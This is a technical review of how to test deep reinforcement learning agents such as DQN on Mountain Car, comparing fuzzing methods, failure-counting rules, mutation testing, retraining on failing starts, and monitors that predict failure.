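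Simulating the episode with a world model may be unnecessary when the test case is only an initial physical state. On Humanoid, a simple classifier that used the world model's summary of the start predicted failures almost as well as the full model. Mountain Car's test cases are also initial physical states.

In Mountain Car, a DQN agent's log is also limited if the agent trained from the default starts, because every recorded start is then at rest between −0.6 and −0.4. The predictor would have to extrapolate to other starts in a wider range. The tester can avoid this by training an agent from the wider range or by adding some random tests of the finished agent to the log.

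### States where a solver had to turn back

A tester can also use the rules of the environment to find dangerous states without any record of failures. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, by Tappler and colleagues, looks for "boundary states", in which one choice leads to success and another makes failure inevitable.

A program finds boundary states by solving the task itself. It follows one sequence of actions as deep as it can, and when it reaches an unsafe state, it backs up and tries another action. Suppose that every path starting with action a from state s₁ leads to an unsafe state. The program returns to s₁, takes action b and gets to s₆ and then s₇. There, action a again leads only to unsafe states, but b reaches the goal. The states s₁ and s₇ are boundary states because the program had to back up to each of them and then found a safe way forward.

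In a random environment, trying an action once may not show every possible outcome. If the rarest outcome has a probability of 10%, the program must try the action 22 times to see it with 90% confidence, by the same formula as for random testing.

To test the agent, the program replays the solution up to a boundary state and lets the agent take over. Other tests start a few steps before or after each boundary state. In a deterministic environment, all these starts are solvable, because the rest of the known solution leads to the goal. A third set of tests tries every combination of actions just before the boundary. Those can end in a state from which the goal is unreachable, so a failure there needs a separate check that the state was solvable.

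Tappler and colleagues tried this on double DQN agents that play Super Mario Bros., a game in which the player runs past enemies and pits. They let each agent play 40 steps from each boundary state and repeated every test ten times. The agent with only two actions, both moves to the right, failed in about 10% of tests, while the agent with the largest set of actions failed in about 38%. Tests that started slightly off the boundary exposed failures that tests from the boundary states had missed.

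The program picks dangerous moments on purpose, so these percentages are not failure rates over a range of starts. They also cover only the route the program happened to find. A trained agent might never take that route, and its own could have different dangers.

The method suits Cart Pole, where a wrong push can make it impossible to save the pole, but not Mountain Car, which has no unsafe states. In Mountain Car, the program would detect a failure only after 200 steps, and with three actions there are far too many sequences of that length to try.

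### What each method needs

| Method | What the tester must have | Agents it can test | Agents in the main experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRT | a good guess at the hardest starts | any | PPO, TQC, DSAC-T |
| STARLA | Q-values, labelled episodes, and a simulator that can resume from an altered state | DQN and others with Q-values for a fixed set of actions | DQN |
| Failure predictors | recorded starts with outcomes, including enough failures or near misses | any | TQC, SAC and others |
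| Boundary states | a rule for unsafe states, and a simulator that can return to an earlier state | any | double DQN |

In a deterministic environment, the program can meet the last requirement by resetting to the usual start and replaying its actions up to the required state. If the environment is random, the same actions may lead to a different state, so the simulator has to save and restore its full state.

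For a DQN agent on Mountain Car, PRT is the easiest of these methods to try, because it needs neither a training log nor access to the network. The tester can also run it with more than one guess. The valley floor is the obvious choice, but a second list of tests centred partway up the right-hand slope would have suited Lin's TQC agent better.

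## Measuring a fuzzing campaign and comparing fuzzers

The ranking of these methods can depend on the measure used to compare them. When Lin and colleagues tested a TQC agent on Mountain Car, MDPFuzz needed fewer tests than PRT to find a failure, but PRT needed less time. The measures below describe a campaign, which is all the tests one method runs on an agent within a fixed budget.

| Measure | Question it answers |
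|---|---|
| Tests to first failure | How soon will the tester know that the agent can fail? |
| Failures per test | How well does the method choose its starts? |
| Failures per hour | How many failures will a given amount of machine time buy? |
| Distinct failures | How many failures remain without the duplicates? |
| Spread of starts | From how many parts of the range does the agent fail? |
| Spread of behaviour | In how many different ways does it fail? |

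The number of tests needed to find the first failure matters most to a tester who plans to stop and fix the agent as soon as it fails. This number is undefined for a run that uses up its budget without finding a failure. Leaving such runs out makes a method look better than it is, so it is safer to also report the share of runs that found a failure.

Failures per test ignores the time a fuzzer spends on its own calculations, which is fair when the simulator is so slow that this time hardly matters. Failures per hour includes this time, but it also depends on the machine and the quality of the fuzzer's code.

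*The Pursuit of Diversity* shows that the ranking of two fuzzers can depend on the measure used. It compares Indago with a version that also searches for varied starts, using a parking agent trained, according to the study, with PPO. Over 50 runs each, Indago found a median of 14.5 failures and the new version 10. But the new version found its first failure 18% sooner, and its failures fell into seven behavioural clusters, compared with five for Indago.

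### Twelve hours on a DQN agent

Kang and colleagues ran the fullest comparison that includes a DQN agent. They gave random testing and five fuzzers 12 hours on each of three tasks, with the same hardware and initial seeds, and repeated every campaign five times. Each fuzzer used the settings its creators recommended. They counted a failure only if a second, independently trained agent passed from the same initial state.

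The team chose agents that seldom fail, because an agent that fails everywhere would hide the differences between fuzzers. The DQN agent for Mountain Car has about 134,000 weights and a failure rate of 1.1%. The table gives the average results for this agent.

| Method | Tests | Distinct valid failures | Share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 446,376 | 5,861 | 1.31% |
| Random testing | 626,885 | 5,731 | 0.91% |
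| Quality-diversity search | 453,012 | 5,455 | 1.20% |
| Diffusion generator | 247,001 | 1,210 | 0.49% |
| SeqDivFuzz | 86,868 | 1,048 | 1.21% |
| CureFuzz | 86,480 | 1,045 | 1.21% |

Random testing ranks second by total failures and fifth by failures per test. An MDPFuzz test was 1.44 times as likely to produce a failure as a random test, but MDPFuzz ran only 71% as many tests. Over 12 hours, it therefore found about 2% more failures than random testing (1.44 × 0.71 ≈ 1.02).

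Even that 2% difference may be due to chance. Across runs, the number of failures had a standard deviation of 1.8% for MDPFuzz and 2.7% for random testing. If the two methods were equally good, their five-run averages would still differ by at least this much about one time in six.

Kang's team also measured how early the failures came, using the area under a curve of failures found against hours elapsed. A failure found in the first hour adds about 11 or 12 to the area, and one found in the last hour adds less than 1. On Mountain Car, MDPFuzz scored 38,280, quality-diversity search 36,556 and random testing 35,330. Quality-diversity search beat random testing despite finding fewer failures in total, because its failures came earlier, after 5.3 hours on average compared with 5.8 for random testing.

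CureFuzz's area of 943 is not comparable with these because it seems to cover only the time until CureFuzz stopped. CureFuzz ran out of seeds within four hours. Counting its 1,045 failures for the remaining eight hours would add at least 8,360 to the area.

The study's text also gives the number of mutations per failure, about one for MDPFuzz on Mountain Car. This conflicts with the table above, where 446,376 tests for 5,861 failures is 76 tests per failure, compared with 109 for random testing. The lower figure could be right if it counts only the successive mutations between an original seed and the failing start. For estimating testing effort, 76 is the more useful figure.

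### Where guidance gained more

The other two agents were a BipedalWalker agent trained with TQC, which failed from 1.6% of random starts, and a CARLA driving agent trained with PPO, which failed from 7.2%. Each ± gives the standard deviation between runs as a percentage of the average.

| Method | BipedalWalker: failures | Share of tests | CARLA: failures | Share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
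| MDPFuzz | 11,945 ± 9% | 3.32% | 291 ± 55% | 15.19% |
| Random testing | 8,026 ± 1% | 1.81% | 157 ± 5% | 6.61% |
| Quality-diversity search | 7,330 ± 3% | 5.56% | 195 ± 68% | 9.02% |
| Diffusion generator | 1,050 ± 5% | 1.04% | 188 ± 9% | 7.92% |
| CureFuzz | 1,000 ± 0% | 1.14% | 140 ± 42% | 6.33% |
| SeqDivFuzz | 97 ± 7% | 1.32% | 77 ± 67% | 3.81% |

On BipedalWalker, MDPFuzz's 49% gain over random testing is far larger than the variation between runs. Its 85% gain on CARLA is less certain because its results varied widely between runs. Even if the two methods were equally good, their five-run averages could differ by this much about one time in eight.

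Kang and colleagues call MDPFuzz's lead statistically significant, but they report one significance result per method, not one per task. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which can't produce a two-sided p-value below 0.0625 from five pairs of runs, so they must have combined runs from different tasks to get below their threshold of 0.05. The result supports MDPFuzz as the best choice over the three tasks together, but doesn't establish that MDPFuzz beats random testing on the DQN agent.

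Quality-diversity search was the best method per test on BipedalWalker. Its tests were three times as likely to produce a failure as random ones, but each took 0.33 seconds instead of 0.10, so it found fewer failures than random testing in 12 hours. If a slower simulator added ten seconds to every episode and the shares in the table stayed the same, quality-diversity search would find about 233 failures in 12 hours and random testing about 77.

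Failure counts can also differ more between experiments than between runs of the same experiment. In a separate experiment on retraining, Kang's team reports 12-hour results for the BipedalWalker agent before retraining. Random testing found 4,399 failures, MDPFuzz 8,952 and quality-diversity search 2,418. All three counts are well below those in the main comparison, and the team doesn't explain why. MDPFuzz found the most failures in both experiments, but quality-diversity search found 91% as many as random testing in the main comparison and 55% as many in this one.

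### Which MDPFuzz the study ran

MDPFuzz has several versions that perform differently. Kang and colleagues say they ran the "updated version" and cite *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, whose Python package can run the fuzzer with or without novelty guidance. They don't say which setting they used.

They probably used the setting without novelty, since they justify their choice by the replication's finding that simpler fuzzing often did better. The running times also fit this explanation, because calculating novelty more than doubled the running time on most of the replication's tasks, but in Kang's experiments an MDPFuzz test took only 40% longer than a random test on Mountain Car and 24% longer on BipedalWalker. If novelty was left out, the results for "MDPFuzz" are for a fuzzer guided only by the return and its sensitivity to small changes, and they provide no evidence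 for the novelty measure in the original design.

### When two failures are the same

Kang's team counts two failures as distinct if they differ in either the initial state or the trajectory. They justify this with the example of a car that hits the same obstacle from two slightly different positions, once because it misjudged the distance and once because it reacted too slowly. Such cases exist, but the rule also separates failures with the same cause. In Mountain Car, the starting position is a number with many decimal places, so almost every failing start counts as distinct.

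Suppose a DQN agent fails from every position between −0.4631 and −0.4609 and passes from every other position in the default range. This single failing region covers 1.1% of the range. A campaign that finds 5,731 failures there could report any of these totals.

| Rule for counting distinct failures | Total |
|---|---|
| Any difference in the start | 5,731 |
| Positions that differ after rounding to four decimal places | 23 |
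| Separate bins, with the range divided into 100 | 2 |
| Separate failing regions | 1 |

The rounding rule, which *DreamTest* uses, still counts many near-copies as separate failures. A loose rule also favours a fuzzer that mutates around known failures, because each small mutation can add one to the total.

If only the position varies, as in Kang's Mountain Car campaigns, the tester can count the failing regions by running the agent from 10,000 evenly spaced positions, which takes about 12 minutes. Neighbouring failures count as one region, so two regions less than 0.00002 apart could be counted as one.

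### Clusters of starts and behaviour

For tasks with more variables, Kang's team grouped similar failures using a procedure from *The Pursuit of Diversity*. It reduces each failure to a few numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most. It then applies k-means, which assigns each failure to the nearest of K cluster centres. Clustering shows how varied the starts are when applied to initial states, and how varied the behaviour is when applied to trajectories.

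The procedure chooses K with the silhouette score. For a single failure, the score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is a failure's average distance to the other failures in its cluster, and b is its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means the clusters are compact and far apart. The procedure increases K only if the average score improves by at least 20%.

Kang's team got the following average numbers of clusters, with starts before the slash and behaviour after it.

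| Method | Mountain Car (DQN) | BipedalWalker (TQC) | CARLA (PPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 2.0 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 13.0 | 4.0 / 2.0 |
| Random testing | 2.0 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 15.8 | 2.0 / 6.2 |
| Quality-diversity search | 2.4 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 16.4 | 4.0 / 4.2 |
| Diffusion generator | 2.0 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 10.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 2.8 / 2.0 | 8.0 / 2.0 | 10.0 / 8.4 |
| CureFuzz | 2.4 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 12.0 / 7.4 |

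On Mountain Car, every method's failures fell into two behavioural clusters in every run. By this measure, the 5,861 failures from MDPFuzz were no more varied than the 1,045 from CureFuzz.

However, this doesn't prove that the DQN agent fails in exactly two ways. The silhouette score is only defined for two or more clusters, and the 20% rule can also stop the count at two. If two clusters score 0.85, three would need to score at least 1.02, but the maximum is 1. Each of two well-separated clusters can therefore contain several kinds of failure that the method doesn't distinguish.

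SeqDivFuzz's lead in the spread of starts on Mountain Car is also weaker than it looks, because a single run separates it from the next two methods, CureFuzz and quality-diversity search. SeqDivFuzz's average of 2.8 clusters, with the reported standard deviation of 39%, fits three runs with two clusters and two with four. The figures for the other two methods fit four runs with two clusters and one with four.

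On BipedalWalker, the study's text describes SeqDivFuzz's value of 8 as the spread of behaviour, but the results table lists it under starts and gives 2.0 for behaviour. According to the table, SeqDivFuzz found failures from starts in many parts of the range, but the failures all looked much alike. Random testing found varied falls from starts that formed only two clusters.

On CARLA, MDPFuzz found the most failures, 291, but the smallest spread of behaviour. The diffusion generator found 188 failures but five times as many behavioural clusters, so a tester who wants to know the different ways the car can crash would learn more from the generator.

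The number of failures can affect the number of clusters, because a larger sample is more likely to include rare behaviours. On BipedalWalker, each of the three methods with more than 7,000 failures had at least 13 behavioural clusters, while each of the three with about 1,000 or fewer had two. Drawing the same number of failures from each method before clustering would make the comparison fairer.

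Kang's team examined four BipedalWalker failures to see whether the clusters reflect different kinds of failure. In the two from one cluster, the robot lost its footing while moving slowly and fell forward. In the two from another, it failed to recover its balance and fell backward. The result is encouraging, but these four examples can't validate the clusters on the other tasks.

*DreamTest* repeats the clustering for every K from 2 to 40, uses the same clusters for all methods, and counts how many each method reaches. A method that leads at nearly every K has a more credible advantage than one that leads only at K = 5. For the paper's three agents, none of them a DQN, searches with the world model reached the most clusters at almost every K.

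### Whether different fuzzers find different failures

Kang and colleagues report that, on every task, different methods found failing starts that barely overlapped. They conclude that the fuzzers explore different regions and recommend combining a fast one, such as MDPFuzz, with one that seeks variety, such as quality-diversity search.

The recommendation is sensible, but low overlap is weak evidence for it if overlap was measured by exact matches. Two runs of random testing with different random seeds would also share almost no starts. In the invented agent above, every method would find its failures in the same narrow region, yet the lists could share no positions.

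A tester can check this by counting two failures as shared if their initial states differ by at most, say, 1% of each variable's range. The overlap between two runs of the same method is the baseline. If MDPFuzz shares 90% of its failures with a second MDPFuzz run but only 30% with quality-diversity search, the two methods find different failures.

### Planting faults to test the tests

None of these measures shows what a campaign missed, because nobody knows how many faults a trained agent has. Mutation testing, an established method for judging tests of ordinary software, avoids this problem by planting known faults and checking whether the tests expose them. Here, "mutation" means a change to the agent or its training program, not to a seed.

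For a DQN agent, the tester might plant a fault by removing the discount factor from the training code or by stopping the code from recording that an episode has ended. The tester then trains some agents with the fault and some without it, and runs both groups from the same set of starts. The set exposes the fault if the faulty agents do clearly worse. A good set exposes a large share of the planted faults.

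*muPRL* (2024), which derives its planted faults from real ones, compares agents in pairs, one normal and one faulty. It counts each agent's successes and failures and uses Fisher's exact test to calculate the probability of so large a difference arising by chance. If the normal agent fails from 2 of 100 starts and the faulty one from 10, that probability is about 0.03, and the starts expose the fault in this pair. With 6 failures instead of 10, it is about 0.28, which is too high to count. The set of starts exposes a fault if it does so in at least half of the pairs, excluding those in which the normal agent did worse.

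*muPRL* measures sensitivity, meaning how well the planted faults distinguish a strong set of starts from a weak one. For DQN agents, sensitivity was 0.60 on Lunar Lander but only 0.11 on Cart Pole, so a weak set would have scored almost as well as a strong one on Cart Pole.

The definition of "clearly worse" also matters. In *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults*, Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues (2023) trained 20 agents for every combination of task, algorithm and fault, and compared three rules for deciding this. The table gives the results for DQN agents on the standard Lunar Lander, with ten planted faults.

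| Rule for exposing a fault | Faults exposed |
|---|---|
| The faulty agent earns less than 90% of its partner's return in at least 80% of pairs | 8 of 10 |
| The returns of the two groups differ significantly | 7 of 10 |
| Faulty agents differ more from normal ones than normal ones do from each other | 8 of 10 |

All three rules missed the fault that added random noise to the reward during training. Normal DQN agents varied a great deal. On Cart Pole, their average return was 414 with a standard deviation of 143, while every normal PPO agent earned 500. A faulty DQN agent can therefore do better than an unlucky normal one, so comparing one faulty agent with one normal agent proves little. In further tests, Tambon and colleagues changed physical properties such as the mass of the pole, not the initial state, so the study doesn't show which initial states expose a fault.

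*DRLMutation* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) defined 107 ways of planting a fault and tried them on five tasks. Most of these faults could damage the agent's decisions without disturbing normal training. Such faults are useful for judging a set of starts because a developer wouldn't notice them by watching the training results. One of the tasks was the continuous-action version of Mountain Car, which an ordinary DQN agent can't play.

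To score a fuzzer this way, a tester would do better to use its pool of passing seeds, especially those that passed narrowly, than to use only its list of failing starts. The normal agent already fails from every start on that list, so a faulty agent can't do worse. Training the agents takes the most computation, since ten faults with 20 agents each require 200 training runs in addition to those for the normal agents.

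### Reading a published result

A claim that one fuzzer beats another is hard to interpret without the details in the table below. The last column gives them for Kang's comparison on the DQN agent.

| Detail | Why it matters | Kang et al., Mountain Car |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Without random testing, thousands of failures may only mean that the agent fails often | random testing |
| Budget | Equal numbers of tests hide the cost of slow guidance, while equal hours include it | 12 hours per campaign |
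| Failure rate | When failures are common, random testing finds them quickly | 1.1%, from 1,000 random tests |
| Range | The same agent can fail often in one range and never in another | position only, at a fixed velocity |
| Validity check | Some failures may come from starts that no agent could solve | a PPO agent had to pass from the same start |
| Repetitions | A single lucky run can decide the ranking | five |

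Whether a difference between fuzzers appears can depend on the test budget. In *DreamTest*, 50 tests on the parking agent found too few new failures to rank three methods. MDPFuzz averaged 0.5 new failures with novelty guidance and 0.7 without it, and random testing averaged 0.5.

### When a campaign finds nothing

Suppose MDPFuzz runs 446,376 tests on a Mountain Car agent and every one passes. Since the environment is deterministic, the tester knows that the agent succeeds from those exact starts. But the tester can't conclude that the failure rate is below 3 in 446,376, because the rule of three doesn't apply to a fuzzer's mutants.

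If a tenth of the tests were independent random starts, the rule applies to those 44,638 and gives a bound of about 0.007%.

A fuzzing campaign that finds no failures is more informative if the tester knows what the fuzzer can find. One way to learn this is to run the fuzzer with the same budget on an earlier version of the agent, or on one with a planted fault, that fails from a small part of the range of initial states. If 19 of 20 such campaigns find a failure, then finding none on the finished agent is good evidence against failures of the same kind that occupy a similar share of the range. If only 5 of 20 do, finding none is weak evidence, however many tests the campaign ran.

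## Using the failures to retrain and monitor the agent

A developer can use the initial states that made the agent fail in a fuzzing campaign to train the agent further, or to train a monitor that warns when an episode is heading for failure.

### How failing starts enter the training data

While a DQN agent trains, it stores each step in a replay buffer as a transition (s, a, r, s′), which holds the state, action, reward and next state. The buffer has a fixed size, so once it is full, new transitions replace the oldest. For each update, the training program draws a small random batch from the buffer and moves the Q-value of each stored action towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′). The transitions don't have to come from the current agent, so a developer can add others.

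The simplest way to use a failing initial state is to start new training episodes from it. The agent may succeed in one of these episodes through exploratory actions, and the transitions from that episode are then added to the replay buffer.

The developer can also add the transitions from the failed episodes themselves, with extra weight so that the program draws them more often. Kang and colleagues built a buffer from 10,000 transitions from failed episodes, each with weight 10, and 90,000 ordinary ones, each with weight 1. The transitions from failed episodes made up a tenth of the buffer but about 53% of the transitions drawn (100,000 / 190,000).

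*Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) describes another way to set the weights, using the size of each transition's temporal-difference error. DQN agents trained this way did better than those trained with equal weights on 41 of 49 Atari games. Unequal weights bias the learned values. The usual correction, given in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025), scales down the updates from transitions that the program draws often. At full strength, this cancels the extra weight on average, so a developer who wants failures to count for more should reduce the correction or switch it off.

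In Mountain Car, the agent can learn little from the transitions of a failed episode alone, because the car never reaches the flag. These transitions can show that an action was worse than the network estimated, but not which action would have worked. If the tester used a second agent to confirm that the start was solvable, that agent's successful episode provides actions that worked, without any extra runs.

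When a failed episode ends at the step limit, the target for its last action should still include the estimated value of the next state. If the program treats the step limit as the end of the task, the target is −1, the same as for reaching the flag. The network would then learn that running out of time is as good as succeeding, and giving this transition extra weight would make the problem worse.

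### Keeping old skills

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) reports that DQN agents periodically repeat old mistakes, no matter how bad they were. As an agent improves, it fails less often, so failures drop out of the replay buffer and the network forgets what led to them. The developer should therefore keep some transitions from episodes that begin in the failing initial states in the buffer until training ends.

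Training on too many failures causes the opposite problem. *AeroRSI* (2026), which trains drones to follow spoken or written directions, warns that a policy trained only on repairs also makes repair movements, such as frequent turns, during the rest of the flight. It therefore keeps training on states that need no repair, using the current policy's own choice as the correct answer. *RoboCoEvo* (2026), a method for robots, trains on equal numbers of original and corrective examples. It also makes small changes to each observed failure state to create more starting states for corrective runs. A fuzzer's mutation operator could make these changes too. Neither method uses a DQN agent.

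### Published repairs

Pang and colleagues repaired the ACAS Xu networks using failures that MDPFuzz had found. They labelled the frames of the failed episodes by hand with actions that would have avoided a collision, then fine-tuned the networks on 13,600 of these frames and 13,600 from random episodes. In 12 hours, MDPFuzz found 139 failures before the repair and 29 after. The average return over 3,000 ordinary starts was 30.73 before the repair and 30.74 after, although a few new failures might not show in an average over so many episodes.

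This was supervised learning, in which every example comes with the right answer. A DQN agent has no such labels, but a program can search for successful episodes to learn from. Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, used this approach to repair double DQN agents:

1. A fuzzer mutates a known solution to the task to produce many different successful episodes.
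2. The program keeps the parts of those episodes that pass close to states where the agent failed, and stores them in a separate buffer that never discards anything.
3. It fills the ordinary buffer with episodes played by the unrepaired agent.
4. It updates the network with batches from both buffers, gradually raising the share of successful examples from zero to a half. An extra term in the training objective pushes the Q-value of each demonstrated action above those of the alternatives.
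5. The agent trains for another 5,000 episodes while still drawing on both buffers, and the tests run again.

On level 4 of Super Mario Bros., the first round of repair fixed most of the original failures but introduced others elsewhere, making the agent less safe overall. A second round fixed most of these new failures, leaving one test that still failed in three of five runs. Training the original agent for 15,000 more episodes without repair did not make it safer, so the gain came from the added examples, not just from more training.

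On level 3, the first round left almost no failing tests, but the agent still earned low rewards because it failed at a point that no test covered. The team found this point from the episode lengths and added successful examples near it. The second round then raised the reward.

The team writes that the share of failing tests fell from 16% to 0.62% in a grid world with lava. The starting figure was probably 1.6%, because the axis on their chart of the same results ends at 3%.

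Wan and colleagues fine-tuned agents on the failed cases from DRLFuzz. They report that this can remove failures caused by too little exploration in training, but some failures have other causes, such as a network too small to represent the right policy.

### Testing during training

Eniser and colleagues didn't wait for a finished agent. They tested it 50 times during training and added the starts where it did worse than it should have to a growing collection. Each new episode began from this collection with probability

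p* = α(1 − Δ)

Here Δ is the average change in reward from one episode to the next, as a share of the highest reward. When rewards vary widely, the program returns to ordinary starting states. With α = 0.35, the value used for the DQN agent, and an average change of 10%, about 32% of episodes would start from the collection.

For the DQN agent, which had to walk to an object in a grid, this retraining left the best-performing versions with fewer bad starts, but the results were mixed for weaker versions. The team kept α low because the task had few bad starts and the agent could overfit to them. Of the five tasks with PPO agents, two showed clear gains, one a small gain and two mixed results. The gains might be smaller on new starts, because the program counted bad starts in the same pool from which it took the extra training starts.

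Evidence from other algorithms is also mixed. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) restarted a game-playing agent from positions it had handled badly. The agent's average regret, which measures how badly it played those positions, fell from 0.655 to 0.296 in 9×9 Go. Some of this drop may be due to chance, because the method selects positions with high measured regret. In *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning* (2018), restarting an agent from stored starting states that had led to failure made it more cautious but didn't raise its average reward. However, average reward is a poor measure of rare failures, because eliminating failures that happen once in 1,000 episodes barely changes it.

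### Why the same fuzzer flatters a repair

Pang's team retested the repaired networks with the same fuzzer that had found the failures used for retraining. A fuzzer with the same seeds and settings tends to return to the same parts of the range, which the agent has just trained on, so it may miss any failures that retraining has caused elsewhere.

Kang's team checked for this on the BipedalWalker agent trained with TQC. They retrained it separately on the failures found by each of six methods, using 50,000 updates from the weighted buffer and no new episodes. They then tested every retrained agent with all six methods for 12 hours each. The table shows the change in the number of failures found, so a negative number is an improvement.

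| Failures used for retraining | Random testing | MDPFuzz | CureFuzz | Diffusion generator | SeqDivFuzz | Quality-diversity search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | −8.1% | −24.5% | −0.2% | −7.9% | +15.3% | −51.2% |
| MDPFuzz | −10.7% | −19.5% | −0.7% | −9.1% | +23.5% | −59.3% |
| CureFuzz | +47.8% | +26.1% | 0.0% | −13.1% | +17.6% | −57.7% |
| Diffusion generator | +27.6% | +15.3% | −2.4% | −14.1% | +17.6% | +2.9% |
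| SeqDivFuzz | −17.5% | −6.7% | −2.0% | −11.9% | −11.8% | −79.5% |
| Quality-diversity search | +15.1% | +30.7% | −1.5% | −19.5% | +22.4% | −41.5% |

After the agent was retrained on failures found by quality-diversity search, the same search found 41.5% fewer failures than before. This was the largest drop for any method when tested on an agent retrained on that method's own failures. But in the same retrained agent, MDPFuzz found 30.7% more failures than before, and random testing found 15.1% more. The 41.5% drop also isn't good evidence that quality-diversity search finds the best failures to train on, because retraining on failures from any of four other methods reduced the number it found by more.

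Only the failures from SeqDivFuzz led to improvements in all six tests. These improvements are given as 17.5% to 79.5% in the study's text, but the smallest in its table is 2.0%. SeqDivFuzz's own failure count fell only from 85 to 75, which could easily be due to chance.

The failure counts before retraining are another reason for caution, because they were well below those in the team's main comparison. MDPFuzz found 11,702 failures in the agent retrained on the quality-diversity failures, more than the 8,952 it found before retraining but slightly fewer than in the main comparison. Comparing the retrained agents with one another avoids this problem. Random testing found 3,629 failures in the agent retrained on SeqDivFuzz's failures and 6,502 in the one retrained on CureFuzz's, so the choice of failures seems to matter.

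### Counting regressions

A regression is an initial state from which the old agent passed but the retrained agent fails. To check for regressions, Kang's team ran each retrained agent from the same 1,000 random initial states.

| Failures used for retraining | Failure rate (1.6% before) | Regressions |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| MDPFuzz | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| CureFuzz | 1.7% | 1.3% |
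| Diffusion generator | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Quality-diversity search | 1.9% | 1.5% |

Retraining the agent on the failures found by quality-diversity search raised the number of failing starts from 16 to 19. It fixed 12 of the 16 old failures but introduced 15 regressions, and the failure rate alone would show only the net increase of three.

If the environment is random, some of these regressions may be due to chance. Rerunning the old agent from the same initial states would show how many apparent regressions chance alone produces.

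A sample of 1,000 starts is also too small to compare failure rates this low. Retraining on the diffusion generator's failures seemed to lower the rate from 1.6% to 1.3%, yet random testing found 27.6% more failures in the retrained agent over 12 hours. Reliably detecting a drop that small takes about 25,000 starts for each agent, or about 40 minutes at the speed of Kang's random tests.

### Monitors that predict failure

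A monitor estimates during an episode whether it will end in failure, so that a person or a backup controller can take over. Kang's team trained one on the BipedalWalker agent's recent observations and actions. This kind of monitor needs no Q-values and works on any policy. The training and test data contained 3,000 sequences of 25 steps, 30% of them from failed episodes.

The monitor classified between 93.2% and 100% of sequences correctly, including when it was tested on failures from a different fuzzer than the one used in training. It gave false alarms on at most 5.2% of the normal sequences, and usually on less than 1%. But 70% of the sequences were normal, so a monitor that never gave an alarm would be right 70% of the time. In the worst case, the monitor was 93.2% accurate with almost no false alarms, which means it missed about 22% of the failures.

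A more serious problem with these figures is that the failing examples were always the last 25 steps before the failure, when the robot may already have been falling. The normal examples came from random points in successful episodes. The results therefore show that the monitor can recognise a failure that is about to happen, but not that it can give a useful warning earlier.

A monitor running throughout a 300-step episode must also classify 276 overlapping sequences of 25 steps. If each had an independent 0.24% chance of a false alarm, about 48% of successful episodes would trigger at least one. Overlapping sequences tend to be classified the same way, so the true figure would be lower, but only a test on whole episodes can measure it.

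In *SMARLA*, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) ran such a test on double DQN agents. Their monitor groups states by their Q-values, as STARLA does, so it needs an agent that has Q-values. It uses a random forest to estimate the probability of failure at every step. The table gives the results for 1,000 episodes of each task.

| Task | Failures predicted | False alarms | Average step of the alarm | Average steps left |
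|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 132 of 132 | 2 | 21 | 74 |
| Cart Pole | 99 of 99 | 11 | 41 | 105 |
| Highway driving | 40 of 59 | 46 | 4 | 3 |

The Mountain Car result is impressive, but "failure" there meant touching the left border, which the agent did in 13% of episodes. In Highway, more than half of the alarms were false. False alarms become a bigger problem as the agent improves, because real failures become rarer.

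Cai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *FMMDP*, report a monitor that uses states and actions, so it doesn't need a Q-network. In six environments, it caught every failure, on average 19 steps ahead, with a false-alarm rate of 2.4%. If that rate applies to whole episodes, the monitor would raise about two false alarms for every correct one when the agent fails in 1.1% of episodes.

Pang's team instead monitored the activity of the network's neurons, which requires white-box access. Given one abnormal and one normal state, their detector would rank the abnormal one as more suspicious at least 78% of the time on each of the five models, compared with 50% for guessing.

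Any of these monitors may need new training data after the agent is retrained, because the agent's behaviour and Q-values will have changed.

### A procedure for retraining and retesting

*Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind* (2022) sets two requirements for a good repair. It should also fix failures of the same type that the developer hasn't seen, and it should preserve performance on cases the network already handled correctly. For a DQN agent, a developer can check both as follows:

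1. **Hold back some failures.** Group the failing starts by region and set aside about 30% of each large group, plus a few whole groups. A purely random split could leave near-copies of the training starts in the test set.
2. **Record the old agent's results.** Save a copy of the agent and run it from at least 10,000 random starts.
3. **Retrain on a mixture.** Begin perhaps a third of the new episodes from the remaining failing starts and the rest from ordinary ones, and keep ordinary transitions in the buffer. Train another copy for the same number of episodes without the failing starts, to see what extra training achieves alone.
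4. **Run the held-back failures.** If the agent now passes from the starts in the large groups but still fails from those in the whole groups, it has learned to handle only the regions it practised.
5. **Retest with another fuzzer.** Run it on both the old and the retrained agent, with the same seeds and time budget, and check that the new failures come from solvable starts.
6. **Repeat the random starts from step 2.** Count the fixed failures and the regressions separately.

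Suppose an agent fails from 110 of 10,000 random starts, and retraining fixes 90 of those failures but adds 40 from starts the agent used to handle. The agent now fails from 60 starts, so its failure rate has fallen from 1.1% to 0.6%. The developer can add the 40 new failures to the training starts and run another round, but will then need a fresh set of random starts to measure the result.
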